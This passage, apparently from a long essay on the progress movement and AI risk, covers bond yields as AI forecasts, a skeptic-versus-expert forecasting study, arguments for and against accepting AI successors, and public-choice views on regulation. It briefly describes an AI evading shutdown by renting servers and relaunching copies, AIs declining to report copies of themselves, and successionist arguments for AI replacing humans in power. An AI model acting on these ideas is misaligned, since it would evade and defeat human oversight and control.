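This version of the argument avoids the problem that Chivers and Yglesias found with shorting stocks, because a boom and a catastrophe move bond prices in the same direction. Both raise interest rates, which lowers the price of existing bonds. If the yield on a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years rose from 2.5 to 5.5 percent, the bond would lose more than half its value. Someone who had bet against it would collect as soon as other investors changed their minds, perhaps many years before any disaster.

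### What rates have been

Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 1.5 percent a year in January 2023, when Chow and his co-authors published their paper, and about 2.5 percent in 2025. In October 2026, short-term Treasuries were paying 4 percent before inflation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says Trump Will 'Pull Out All The Stops' For AI*. Even with no inflation, the real return would be 4 percent, far below the 11 percent that goes with 10 percent growth. Investors evidently didn't expect explosive growth or a large chance of extinction right away.

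Chow and colleagues argued that if long-term rates are low, either investors are right that transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or they are badly wrong and others could profit by betting against them. Long-term rates have risen since 2023, as anyone making that bet would have wanted. But central banks were fighting inflation and governments were borrowing heavily, so the rise isn't good evidence about AI.

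Low interest rates are strong evidence that investors are not confident of rapid AI growth, but investors may still see a substantial chance of it. Suppose they were certain that growth would stay at 2 percent for twenty years and then jump to 10 percent for the next ten. With γ at 1, the 30-year rate would be about 5.7 percent instead of 3 percent. If they gave that future a one in four chance, the rate would be about 3.5 percent, and other forces can easily move rates by that half point.

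The formula also predicts rates that are too high even without AI. With γ at 2 and ordinary growth, it gives 5 percent, but safe government debt has usually paid much less. Economists have known about this puzzle for decades. One common explanation is that people accept low returns on safe assets because they fear bad times, which is a reason to be careful about inferring a forecast from the level of rates.

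Investors might also have the right information and still fail to correct the price. An investor who is right about AI in 2045 could lose money for fifteen years first, and few clients leave their savings in a fund with such losses. Anyone who thinks AI will soon make money unimportant has little reason to make the bet.

AI could even lower interest rates. In a passage Cowen posted in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), Nicholas Decker pointed out that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. If people expect to be able to buy something wonderful in twenty years, such as a treatment that reverses aging, a dollar will be worth more to them then, and they will save for it.

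The economist Caleb Maresca has reached opposite results with different models. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) concluded that expecting transformative AI could raise interest rates well before it arrived. His newer paper, whose abstract Cowen posted in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), drops the assumption that everyone is alike. In its baseline, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero and the extra return investors demand for holding stocks rises from 6 percent to over 20. Maresca advises caution about inferring AI forecasts from bond yields. The fall in the safe rate is plausible because people who expect AI to take their wages have a reason to save even if the economy is booming.

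### When skeptics and worried experts compare forecasts

The other way to estimate the danger is to ask people and make them defend their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the forecasting tournament that Matt Clancy used in his study of science, tried this with 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, recruited through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The participants read, made forecasts and argued with one another for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

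The skeptics' median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their forecasts cited the attention politicians and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, because each could summarize the other's case well.

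Bond prices cannot show which group is right. If every investor believed there was a 20 percent chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, the risk would be about 0.3 percent a year, and by the formula above interest rates would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points.

The groups also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, would find that an AI could gain resources, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. As an example of how far a good question could move someone, it described a skeptic who puts the risk at 1 percent and would move to 0.4 percent if a certain event didn't happen, or to about 3.4 percent if it did, which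 is still far below the worried group. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, perhaps because people would take that as a sign that something surprising had happened.

The participants disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the precedent of humans, whose arrival led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

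The skeptics and the worried group were much closer on the long run. The skeptics' median forecast was a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group's was 40 percent. Much of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about timing and about which outcomes count. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a world in which AI ruled over billions of comfortable humans would not qualify. The skeptics did not think their numbers were reassuring. One said that a 1 percent risk was high, and another thought a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity justified the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

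Most of the questions resolve in 2030, so nobody can yet say which group forecast the near term better. The July 2026 attack is relevant to the ARC Evals question but doesn't settle it, because breaking into other companies' computers is only part of what the question requires. One reader of the study asked how hard it would have to be to turn the AI off. An AI could rent servers from several cloud companies and start a new copy whenever someone deletes one, which is much easier than breaking into secure data centers and running there undetected. Unless the judges agree on how hard the AI must be to turn off, the skeptics and the worried experts could disagree in 2030 about whether the event happened.

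## Whether humans should stay in charge or accept AI successors

People who agree on what AI will probably do and how fast technology should advance can still disagree about whether the result would be a disaster, because they disagree about whom progress is for. If progress is for human beings, a rich and inventive world that people no longer ran would be at least a partial failure. If it is for intelligence in general, that world could be a success, perhaps even with no humans left in it. Jason Crawford thinks progress is for humans. Critics call people who take the other view successionists, because they accept AI succession, in which AI systems replace humans as the main holders of power.

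### Humanity as a board of directors

Crawford calls his philosophy techno-humanism. He thinks technology is good because it improves human life, largely by giving people more choices and control over their surroundings. According to Foresight Institute's *Jason Crawford on How Technology Expands Human Choice and Control*, a podcast summary, he wants people to aim to control climate change instead of stopping it, and to build a "thermostat for the Earth."

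AI is a hard case for this philosophy because it could make the choices itself. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, a chapter of his manifesto from July 2025, Crawford predicts that people will move up into management, with software engineers leading teams of AI programmers and researchers running laboratories of AI scientists. When AI can do those jobs too, he expects many more people to be able to run companies, since AI employees don't need recruiting or motivating and never quit. When AI can also be the chief executive, he expects people to remain the owners, with humanity as "the board of directors for the economy and the world."

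Crawford insists that the board has to govern, which means people should question the AIs' advice, check facts themselves, and replace AIs that do badly. He warns of a future like the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after fat, passive humans and hide the truth from them. This kind of dependence can already happen on a small scale. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick reports that students who use ChatGPT for homework without guidance learn less, because it does the work for them.

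The amount of checking people would have to do is a problem for Crawford's plan. He estimates that by about 2037 the United States will have enough computing power to give every American the equivalent of 100 assistants. If each assistant worked around the clock and made one decision an hour that deserved a minute of its owner's attention, the owner would need 40 hours a day to review them. People would have to leave most of the checking to other AIs.

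Crawford accepts this in his reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that AI will make the economy too fast and complicated for humans to oversee. He argues that AIs can help people understand a complicated world, and can test one another's work and debate one another's plans. He wants the AIs that check one another to come from different models, because an AI might not report a copy of itself.

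Company boards already have trouble with managers who know more than they do. Economists call what these managers take for themselves agency rents, and Robin Hanson expects AIs to extract them too. Shareholders can take managers to court, and Crawford would rely on law enforcement to stop rogue AIs. But if AIs also did most of the work of courts and police, people's property rights would depend on the AIs' willingness to enforce them.

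Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, also used the word techno-humanism in his 2023 reply to Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Ngo agreed that optimism about technology had been right for almost all of history, and he complained that a malaria vaccine had spent 23 years in clinical trials. But he thought technology had also made wars larger, made cruelty possible on the scale of factory farming, and given reckless people more dangerous tools. He would have remained a techno-optimist despite these problems if it weren't for AI.

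Ngo's reason is that people who are free to make their own decisions tend to make the world better by human standards. If AI agents made many of the decisions, they would instead push the world toward whatever they valued. This is a strong point because the usual case for freedom and markets assumes that humans are making the choices. He therefore wants much more research into how AIs acquire motives, what people actually value, and how societies could make better decisions, for instance through prediction markets and new voting systems.

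Ngo gives AI a larger role than Crawford does. He thinks AIs might look after human values better than humans have, and that they will most likely become wise teachers who advise people without overriding them. He would still keep AIs out of positions where they could accumulate power unless there were very good reasons to trust them.

### The case for successors

Hanson argues that people who fear AI mostly fear a changed future. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, written in 2023 after he recorded conversations with more than a dozen people, he points out that even without AI, later generations would have very different values, grow richer and more capable than their elders, and push them out of power, perhaps violently. He asks why anyone should worry more when the descendants are AIs, and answers that people vary in how partial they feel toward humans. He says the most partial expect AIs to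 be selfish and deceptive, much as people partial to their own race think worse of others.

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyzes Hanson's accusation of prejudice. Worried people think AIs are more likely than future humans to murder everyone, or to want things that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks neither is true, and concludes that their extra fear is prejudice. Carlsmith notes that the whole dispute is about whether AIs are more dangerous than future humans. Hanson's evidence of prejudice is that the worried people's opinions go together, but they would also go together in someone who had good grounds for thinking AIs dangerous.

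Hanson made a more positive case in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, an August 2023 essay in the online magazine Quillette, where he calls AIs "literally our descendants." He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behavior of one's descendants, and he thinks most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that people are now giving AIs human traits such as laughter, friendship and respect for law, and that those AIs will tend to pass these traits on to the AIs they build. Since natural selection favors instincts that protect descendants, he thinks it is a mistake to fight our AI descendants for being strange. He compares stopping AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because the people in space would eventually outnumber those at home.

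Sharing a culture, however, does not make someone a safe heir. The Romans absorbed Greek art and philosophy and spread them across Europe, but in 146 BC they destroyed Corinth, killed its men and sold its women and children into slavery. The Corinthians had good reason to fear the Romans, even though the Romans were partly their descendants in Hanson's sense. Nor does it matter much what natural selection favors, since people who use contraception go against it without making a mistake.

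Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for developing reinforcement learning (training by reward), thinks power will pass to AIs, or to humans augmented by AI, whatever people feel about it. He gave four reasons in a 2025 interview with Patel. There is no consensus about how to run the world and no organization that could impose one. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. And over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

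Sutton regards AI succession as a new stage in the history of the universe, in which living things design other intelligent beings instead of only reproducing. He said people could choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he urged people to embrace the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure."

Patel accepted the four steps of Sutton's argument but did not share his comfort with AI succession. He said that if the next generation of humans were going to be Nazis, their being human would not be a reason to give them power. He also said that someone in Russia in the 1900s who wanted change should have asked what kind before supporting it. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and added that change ought to be voluntary. But he also argued that succession is inevitable because nobody has the authority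 to prevent it, and a change that people cannot refuse is hard to call voluntary.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, does without the family comparison. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the movement launched with a May 2022 tweet by the pseudonymous Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and use it up, and that life, intelligence and capitalism exist because they are good at this. They want to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding the process up. Most of the available energy is beyond Earth, so they expect intelligence to spread to the stars in nonbiological form. They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate," and they compare insisting on the human form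 to believing that the sun goes round the Earth.

One reader replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. The reader was right that a physical tendency doesn't determine what people should want. The tendency doesn't clearly favor minds either, since a forest fire uses up energy much faster than a library does. Jezos and bayeslord make a better argument that competition leads people to find uses for a new technology that no central planner would think of. Crawford could accept that argument without giving up his loyalty to humans.

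### Smith's kind successors

Noah Smith falls between Crawford and the successionists. In his February 2026 essay on AI risk, he wrote that he had always believed something posthuman would eventually replace humanity, whether godlike AIs, a hive mind or modified humans. He had assumed it would belong to "the general human family" and would probably be on people's side. The future he hopes for resembles Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which AIs run civilization and protect humans who have little left to do. He finds that future wistful and a bit sad, but not terrifying.

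Smith compares how AIs might treat humans to a much nicer version of how the United States treats Native Americans today. The comparison is less comforting than he intends, because the country began to treat Native Americans better only after it had taken most of their land. Native Americans also gained votes and lawyers, and it is unclear what would give humans similar leverage over AIs.

Days earlier, Smith had been gloomier, which he later blamed partly on a sick pet rabbit. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) wrote that the rabbit had accidentally bitten his finger, and that a tiger would have killed him. People usually keep pets weaker than themselves, he wrote, but from now on "we'll all be sleeping next to a tiger." So Smith's hope depends on the AIs' character, whereas Crawford wants people to keep the power to fire them.

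### Comfort without control

Suppose AIs come to run the economy and the government peacefully. People live longer and richer lives than ever but no longer decide anything important. Crawford would consider this a failure, while Smith would accept it with regret.

Hanson would see little wrong with a future in which AIs run things. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he notes that critics reject such a future even if the AIs earned their positions under the same rules that now decide which humans run things. He also advises people not to enslave AIs. Because AIs are easy to copy, he expects competition to push their wages down to about what it costs to run them, so people would lose little by freeing them and could live well on their other property.

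Sutton points out that most people already have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, or even over their own governments. He has a point, since many people might hardly notice if AIs took charge. But rulers need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some leverage even when they don't use it. If AIs did all the work, people would lose this leverage and depend on the AIs to keep treating them well. Smith mentions E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops," in which a machine provides for everyone until it breaks down and most of them starve.

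Hanson answers that law and competition, not goodwill, keep the peace today. A group that seized everyone else's property would have to fear a later coalition doing the same to it. He observes that working adults could kill all the retirees and take their savings, but they don't. However, workers expect to retire and have retired parents, while AIs will never become human.

### Extinction followed by flourishing AI

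Crawford thinks progress would lose its purpose if every human died, even if AIs went on to build a civilization full of science, art and happy minds. Ngo says he shudders at Nick Land, a philosopher who influenced Andreessen and e/acc and who wrote approvingly that "nothing human makes it out of the near future."

The successionists don't recommend killing anyone. Hanson thinks a violent AI revolution is unlikely, and Sutton wants change to be voluntary, which rules one out. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls it a smear to say that people who accept e/acc's premises are fine with murderous AI. The commenter says Jezos doesn't expect murderous AI because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. This reason gives humans little protection, because if there were a thousand conscious AIs for every person, killing everyone would reduce the number of conscious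 minds by only about 0.1 percent.

AI successors might also not be conscious. Jezos and bayeslord say nobody needs to worry about intelligent but unconscious "zombies" because conscious minds would outcompete them, but they offer no evidence that consciousness is an advantage. One of Hanson's readers suggested that people worried about AI picture something without values, like automated factories building self-driving cars with nobody left to ride in them. Hanson expects AIs to have values because companies will design them for jobs that humans now do. If he is wrong, nobody would flourish in a world left to AIs, and even if he is right, the AIs' happiness would not compensate the people who died.

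### Gradual merging

In a gentler scenario, people gradually merge with machines, perhaps starting with brain implants, until their descendants are mostly artificial. This is the future both sides could most easily accept. Sutton counts augmented humans as successors, and Smith included modified humans in what he expected to replace humanity. Crawford's standard of choice and control does not obviously rule it out, provided people choose the changes and keep making the decisions.

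Hanson's preferred version is the "em," a copy of a particular human brain running on a computer. He considers ems far more human than other AIs and thinks they might remain cheaper for many important tasks for a long time. Ngo took the term techno-humanism from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who used it for the idea of upgrading people so that they still matter in a world of AI. Ngo broadly agrees with Harari but thinks such upgrades are a long way off. The state of brain mapping supports him. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has roughly 86 billion. AI will therefore probably surpass people at most work well before anyone can copy a human brain.

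Merging could also be less voluntary than it sounds. If implants made workers much more productive, people would still be free to refuse them but might then struggle to find jobs.

### Why P(doom) does not sort the camps

Charles Jones's rule for a one-time gamble counts the future as worth nothing if everyone dies. A successionist could replace the zero with S, the value of a world that AIs inherit. The largest extinction risk worth taking becomes

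d* = (U(with AI) − U(without AI)) / (U(with AI) − S)

In the earlier example, with values of 95 without AI and 100 with it, the highest acceptable risk of extinction was 5 percent. If a world of AI successors is worth 50, the limit rises to 10 percent. If it is worth 90, the limit is 50 percent, and at 95 or more any risk is acceptable. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 40 percent could therefore reach opposite conclusions about building AI. This reasoning works only for someone who values the future impartially, because a person who mainly wants to stay alive gains nothing from a world of AI successors.

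Sutton comes closest to this position among the people discussed here. He treats the end of human dominance as practically certain and tells people to be proud of it. He told Patel that some outcomes could be bad, but NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he told a Singapore audience that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good." Hanson is a less clear example. He minds replacement less than most people do, but his calm may come from his view that an AI apocalypse soon would require too many unlikely things to happen together.

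Clara Collier's complaint that people mean different things by P(doom) applies to Smith too. He put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent while already believing that something posthuman would eventually replace humanity. If P(doom) had included people losing control of civilization, his figure would have been close to 100 percent. Someone with Crawford's values could also think extinction very unlikely and still be alarmed, because AIs that kept everyone alive and comfortable could still take away what Crawford thinks progress is for.

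## Accepting the risk but rejecting the regulation

Keeping humans in charge of AI would in practice mean giving power over it to particular humans, most likely government officials. Many people in the progress movement accept that AI may be dangerous but distrust those officials enough to think regulation would make things worse. Their reasons come mostly from public choice, the branch of economics that treats politicians, regulators and lobbyists as self-interested. George Mason University, where Tyler Cowen teaches, has been a center of the field since the 1980s.

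### Why regulators might do harm

An official who approves a dangerous product may lose a career over it, while nobody can name the people who died because an official took too long to approve a good one. In 1962 President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration, who had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. She deserved it, but it is hard to imagine a president honoring someone for approving a heart drug a year early, even if that saved more lives. Officials who approved AI models would fear the first disaster involving a model they had passed, and worry less about the cures a rejected model might have led to. This bias does harm when the damage from either kind of mistake would be limited. If one kind could cause human extinction, people might want an agency that leans toward caution.

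Companies also shape the rules that govern them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly where, protected existing airlines by not admitting a single new major carrier. Yet Clara Collier cites aviation as an industry that competent regulators helped, and the separate agency that certified aircraft and pilots did help make flying safe. Regulators seem much more likely to serve existing companies when they decide who may enter the business, and an agency that licensed AI developers would have that power.

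Emergency powers often outlast the emergency. The United States began withholding income tax from paychecks in 1943 to pay for the war and still does, though it ended food rationing soon after the war. Such powers probably last longer when officials find them useful, and officials would find control over AI very useful.

Governments could also misuse AI. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, a March 2026 Persuasion interview, Ball describes a dispute over Anthropic's contract with the Department of War. The contract restricted the use of Anthropic's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and kill targets without human involvement. When Anthropic refused to drop those restrictions, the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which keeps military contractors from using Claude. A government that also had to approve each new model could have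 threatened the company with much more. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that governments will take more control of advanced AI because the security risks are real. But he warns that trusting them blindly could leave that control with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees."

### Cowen, Thierer and Ball

Cowen has given few details about regulation beyond his complaint on EconTalk that people worried about AI are too ready to empower the state. If nobody can foresee AI's effects, as he thinks, officials can't either. But uncertainty about what regulation would do isn't evidence that it would do harm. To argue that it would, he needs public-choice evidence, which mostly concerns ordinary industries. His distrust of government also has limits, since he signed the economists' call in July 2026 for guardrails and institutions to steer AI.

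Adam Thierer, who spent years at the Mercatus Center, which Cowen directs at George Mason University, states the position most generally. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that the law should let people try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm, and that society can deal with most other problems as they appear. For AI, he would rely mainly on existing law, such as consumer protection and product recalls, and on informal standards that are easy to revise. In a 2023 paper for the R Street Institute, a think tank, he rejected proposals for worldwide control of AI, partly because rival powers would not cooperate.

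Thierer's rule has an exception for serious harm, so someone who finds the case for AI catastrophe compelling could accept the rule and still want to regulate AI. His remedies also work less well for some products. A company can recall a faulty toaster, but not a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Ball expects much more upheaval than most skeptics of regulation do. He was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. On the 80,000 Hours podcast that year, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. He thought an AI was unlikely to rebel, but feared a future in which AIs do nearly all the mental work and a few wealthy people live off what they own.

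Ball still opposed most proposals to regulate AI, because "regulation invites path dependency." He gave the example of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They might keep a few companies from becoming too powerful, or they might turn out to be terrible, and a law passed now could settle the matter before anyone knows. He would bet his own money on a forecast he held with 60 or 70 percent confidence, but he wanted more certainty before imposing a policy on other people. He made an exception for well-defined problems. Governments already know that quantum computers could break existing encryption, for instance, so he thought they were right to prepare new codes.

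Ball also worries that interest groups would take over a new agency. He expects teachers, actors and therapists to fight AI as it threatens their jobs, and notes that Nevada and Illinois have already barred chatbots from providing mental health care. If Congress created a powerful agency to prevent AI-made pandemics, he argues, these groups would try to use it to protect their jobs, and it would have less attention for pandemics. This is a good reason to give a safety agency narrow powers, but it doesn't show that such an agency would do nothing for safety.

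The host, Rob Wiblin, objected that people who wait until they can see the danger may not have time to write the rules, and that passing rules early would let governments learn from mistakes. Ball answered that a democratic government is supposed to react to its citizens and finds it very hard to act ahead of them. Even if he is right, waiting could still be dangerous.

Ball suggested an alternative modeled on bank supervision. Examiners sometimes warn a bank about a practice that breaks no rule but could become a problem, then check again some months later. Several private organizations could inspect AI companies this way, and the government would license and occasionally audit those organizations.

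By April 2026 Ball wanted the government to do more. Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos that it considered too good at hacking to release generally. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball still rejected nationalization and licensing. He argued that no single body could handle such a range of risks, and that licensing would concentrate too much power. But he wrote that "AI really is different" and that laissez-faire was unlikely to work. He wanted national transparency rules, government testing for security risks, and private verifiers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan had already proposed that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses, which would spare small companies much of the burden.

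Stout (2026) responded to Ball in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* with a useful test for any proposed rule. He takes for granted that AI is risky, as electricity and aviation are, and asks where the risk arises and whether the rule addresses it there.

### The nuclear precedent

Progress writers' usual example of a technology ruined by regulation is nuclear power. American utilities canceled every reactor they ordered after 1973, and then ordered none for about thirty years. According to a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, some plants begun in the late 1960s cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt to build, in 2010 dollars and before interest. Most plants finished in the 1980s cost several times as much.

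Regulation contributed to this. The physicist Bernard Cohen estimated that between the early and late 1970s, new rules increased the steel in a plant by 41 percent, the concrete by 27 percent and the piping by 50 percent. Some rules changed during construction, so builders had to tear out finished work. Regulators also require companies to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable." Jack Devanney, an engineer whose book Crawford reviewed favorably in 2021, argues that this standard prevents nuclear power from ever becoming cheap, because any saving makes another safety measure look reasonable.

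People disagree about how much regulation contributed to the decline. Reactor orders collapsed several years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Growth in electricity demand, which had been about 7 percent a year, slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made slow projects very expensive. Utilities canceled coal plants too. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed over half of the rise in costs from 1976 to 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers, though regulation may have caused some of the extra supervision. They also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase. South Korea regulated its reactors and still brought costs down, partly by building the same designs repeatedly.

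Nuclear power is clearer evidence of the bias in whom people blame. By one widely used estimate, coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power kills far fewer than one. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so one that replaced coal would save about 200 lives a year, or fewer if the coal plants were cleaner. Few people blamed nuclear regulators for the deaths from coal that reactors could have prevented.

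In the exchange with Crawford, Collier traced the overregulation of nuclear power to a reasonable fear of nuclear weapons. Restrictions on the weapons themselves have a better record. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections and treaties probably helped, though so did American promises to defend allies. AI is harder to separate into dangerous and useful parts, because a model that finds security holes can help people repair them or exploit them.

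### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Thierer's advice to deal with problems as they appear assumes that people will survive them. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to write better rules. Public-choice writers can answer that a dictatorship armed with AI might also be permanent. Since both dangers are real, this reply supports rules that reduce the risk of extinction without putting one agency in control, rather than leaving AI alone.

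The economic cost of regulation rarely decides the matter for someone who takes the danger seriously. If the rules wiped out all the growth that Cowen expects from AI for ten years, people would end up about 5 percent poorer than they would otherwise have been, which is $4,000 a year on an income of $80,000. At the $10 million per life that Charles Jones uses, that would be worth paying to reduce each person's chance of dying by 1 in 2,500 per year. The calculation leaves out any medicines that the rules would delay, and it assumes that the rules work, which the skeptics doubt.

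Whether they work depends partly on the kind of rule.

| Rule | What officials control | How a leading company could exploit it | Where it fails against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Who may train or release a model | Push for requirements that rivals can't afford | Officials may approve a dangerous model |
| Disclosure | What companies must report | Publish a lot while revealing little | A company can report a danger and carry on |
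| Outside audits | Who may act as an auditor | Choose a lenient auditor | The auditor may have no power to stop anything |
| Liability | Little in advance, since courts decide later | Outspend victims in court | Nobody may be left to sue |

Disclosure, audits and liability are harder to capture than licensing because none of them lets officials decide who may compete. *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026) summarizes a proposal that starts with gathering information. It would require companies to publish some facts about their systems, report others to the government, and let third parties check both. It would also protect employees who report risks. Governments could do this before deciding whether stronger measures were necessary.

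In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported on a draft bill in Congress that went further. It would make leading developers hire government-licensed auditors, similar to the private inspectors Ball had proposed, to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. The draft did not force companies to follow the auditors' advice, though an aide said the final version would. In exchange, the bill would block state laws on AI development for three years. Auditors may be too lenient when the companies they judge hire them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to securities that later collapsed. A government office that assigned the auditors would reduce this problem.

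Public-choice reasoning applies to company executives as well as officials. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cannot align his moral concerns with his self-interest, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf adds that bank examiners are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. Ball's private inspectors would need the same backing.

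### The government steps in anyway

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary testing program for advanced models. A Hoover Institution paper notes that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Ball predicted that it would lead to licensing anyway. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said that to comply, it had to disable both models for all customers. OpenAI soon limited GPT-5.6 to a few companies at the government's request.

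In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball wrote that the prediction had come true, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He had an interest in the matter, because he had announced about a week earlier that he was joining OpenAI. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball explained that delay is so expensive because AI companies have only a few months to profit from a model before competitors catch up.

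The June events only partly support Ball's view of the order. The government used existing export controls against Anthropic, so declining to pass AI laws had not stopped officials from intervening, and they had to improvise with old powers and no published standard. Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator* concludes that cyberattacks now give a regulator a definite harm to prevent, and that the government should design that regulator properly. Ball's complaint that nobody knew the requirements is also a good argument for writing them down.

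### The argument over pacing

In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support international work on tools that could deliberately "pace" the automation of AI research. Ball signed too, and in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he said that he and most signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. In other words, they wanted to prevent a sudden acceleration.

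In August, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, the movement's own think tank, took up the idea in a guest post on Noah Smith's blog. They proposed identifying the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks and encouraging companies to move resources from them to safety work and useful applications. They feared that unprepared politicians would panic and adopt something worse, such as a proposed ban on AI data centers. They therefore recommended steps that would do little harm if the risks proved small, including better information about automated research, technology for verifying agreements, and stronger defenses. They also wanted to extend America's lead over China, and one reader asked how companies could do that while holding back their most advanced work.

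Amodei made the same two demands in September. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, giving companies an antitrust waiver so they could agree on limits, and seeking coordination with China. He also wanted tighter export controls on chips. Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The article counters with Stigler's theory that companies seek regulation because it benefits them.

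There is some reason to worry about an antitrust waiver. In 1933 Congress let industries write their own codes of competition, and many used them to fix prices and limit output until the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1935. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, proposed an industry consortium with narrow antitrust exemptions for sharing safety practices and coordinating delays. Outside evaluators might keep such a consortium to its purpose, but its members could also use coordinated delays to limit competition.

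Smith argued on Noahpinion that a slowdown would hurt the leading companies because upstarts could catch up, so their calls for one must be sincere. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that they may be sincere but says a slowdown would also help them strategically. Ball's remark about the short life of a new model suggests one way this could work. If every rival slowed down, each company could sell its best model for longer before having to pay for the next. If Chinese companies or the makers of open models kept going, this advantage would soon disappear. A slowdown would therefore help the leaders most if nearly everyone joined, which is also when it would do the most for safety, so the companies' motives can't settle whether it is a good policy.

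Enforcement is a more serious problem. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test ban covered only nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance. From outside, a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering everyday questions. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can even measure the frontier. Without a reliable measure, a speed limit would leave much to officials' discretion, which public-choice economists fear. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, responded to calls for a slowdown by pointing to product liability. The ChinaTalk panel also discussed how an eighteen-month pause might set back cancer cures.

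James Pethokoukis had doubted that AI development would slow down. *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, published in Faster, Please!, lists his reasons, including political polarization, the money at stake and competition with China. He still favored continued AI progress, but he now thought prediction markets might be a sign of a coming slowdown. His earlier skepticism about government was of a different kind, since he expected it to do too little.

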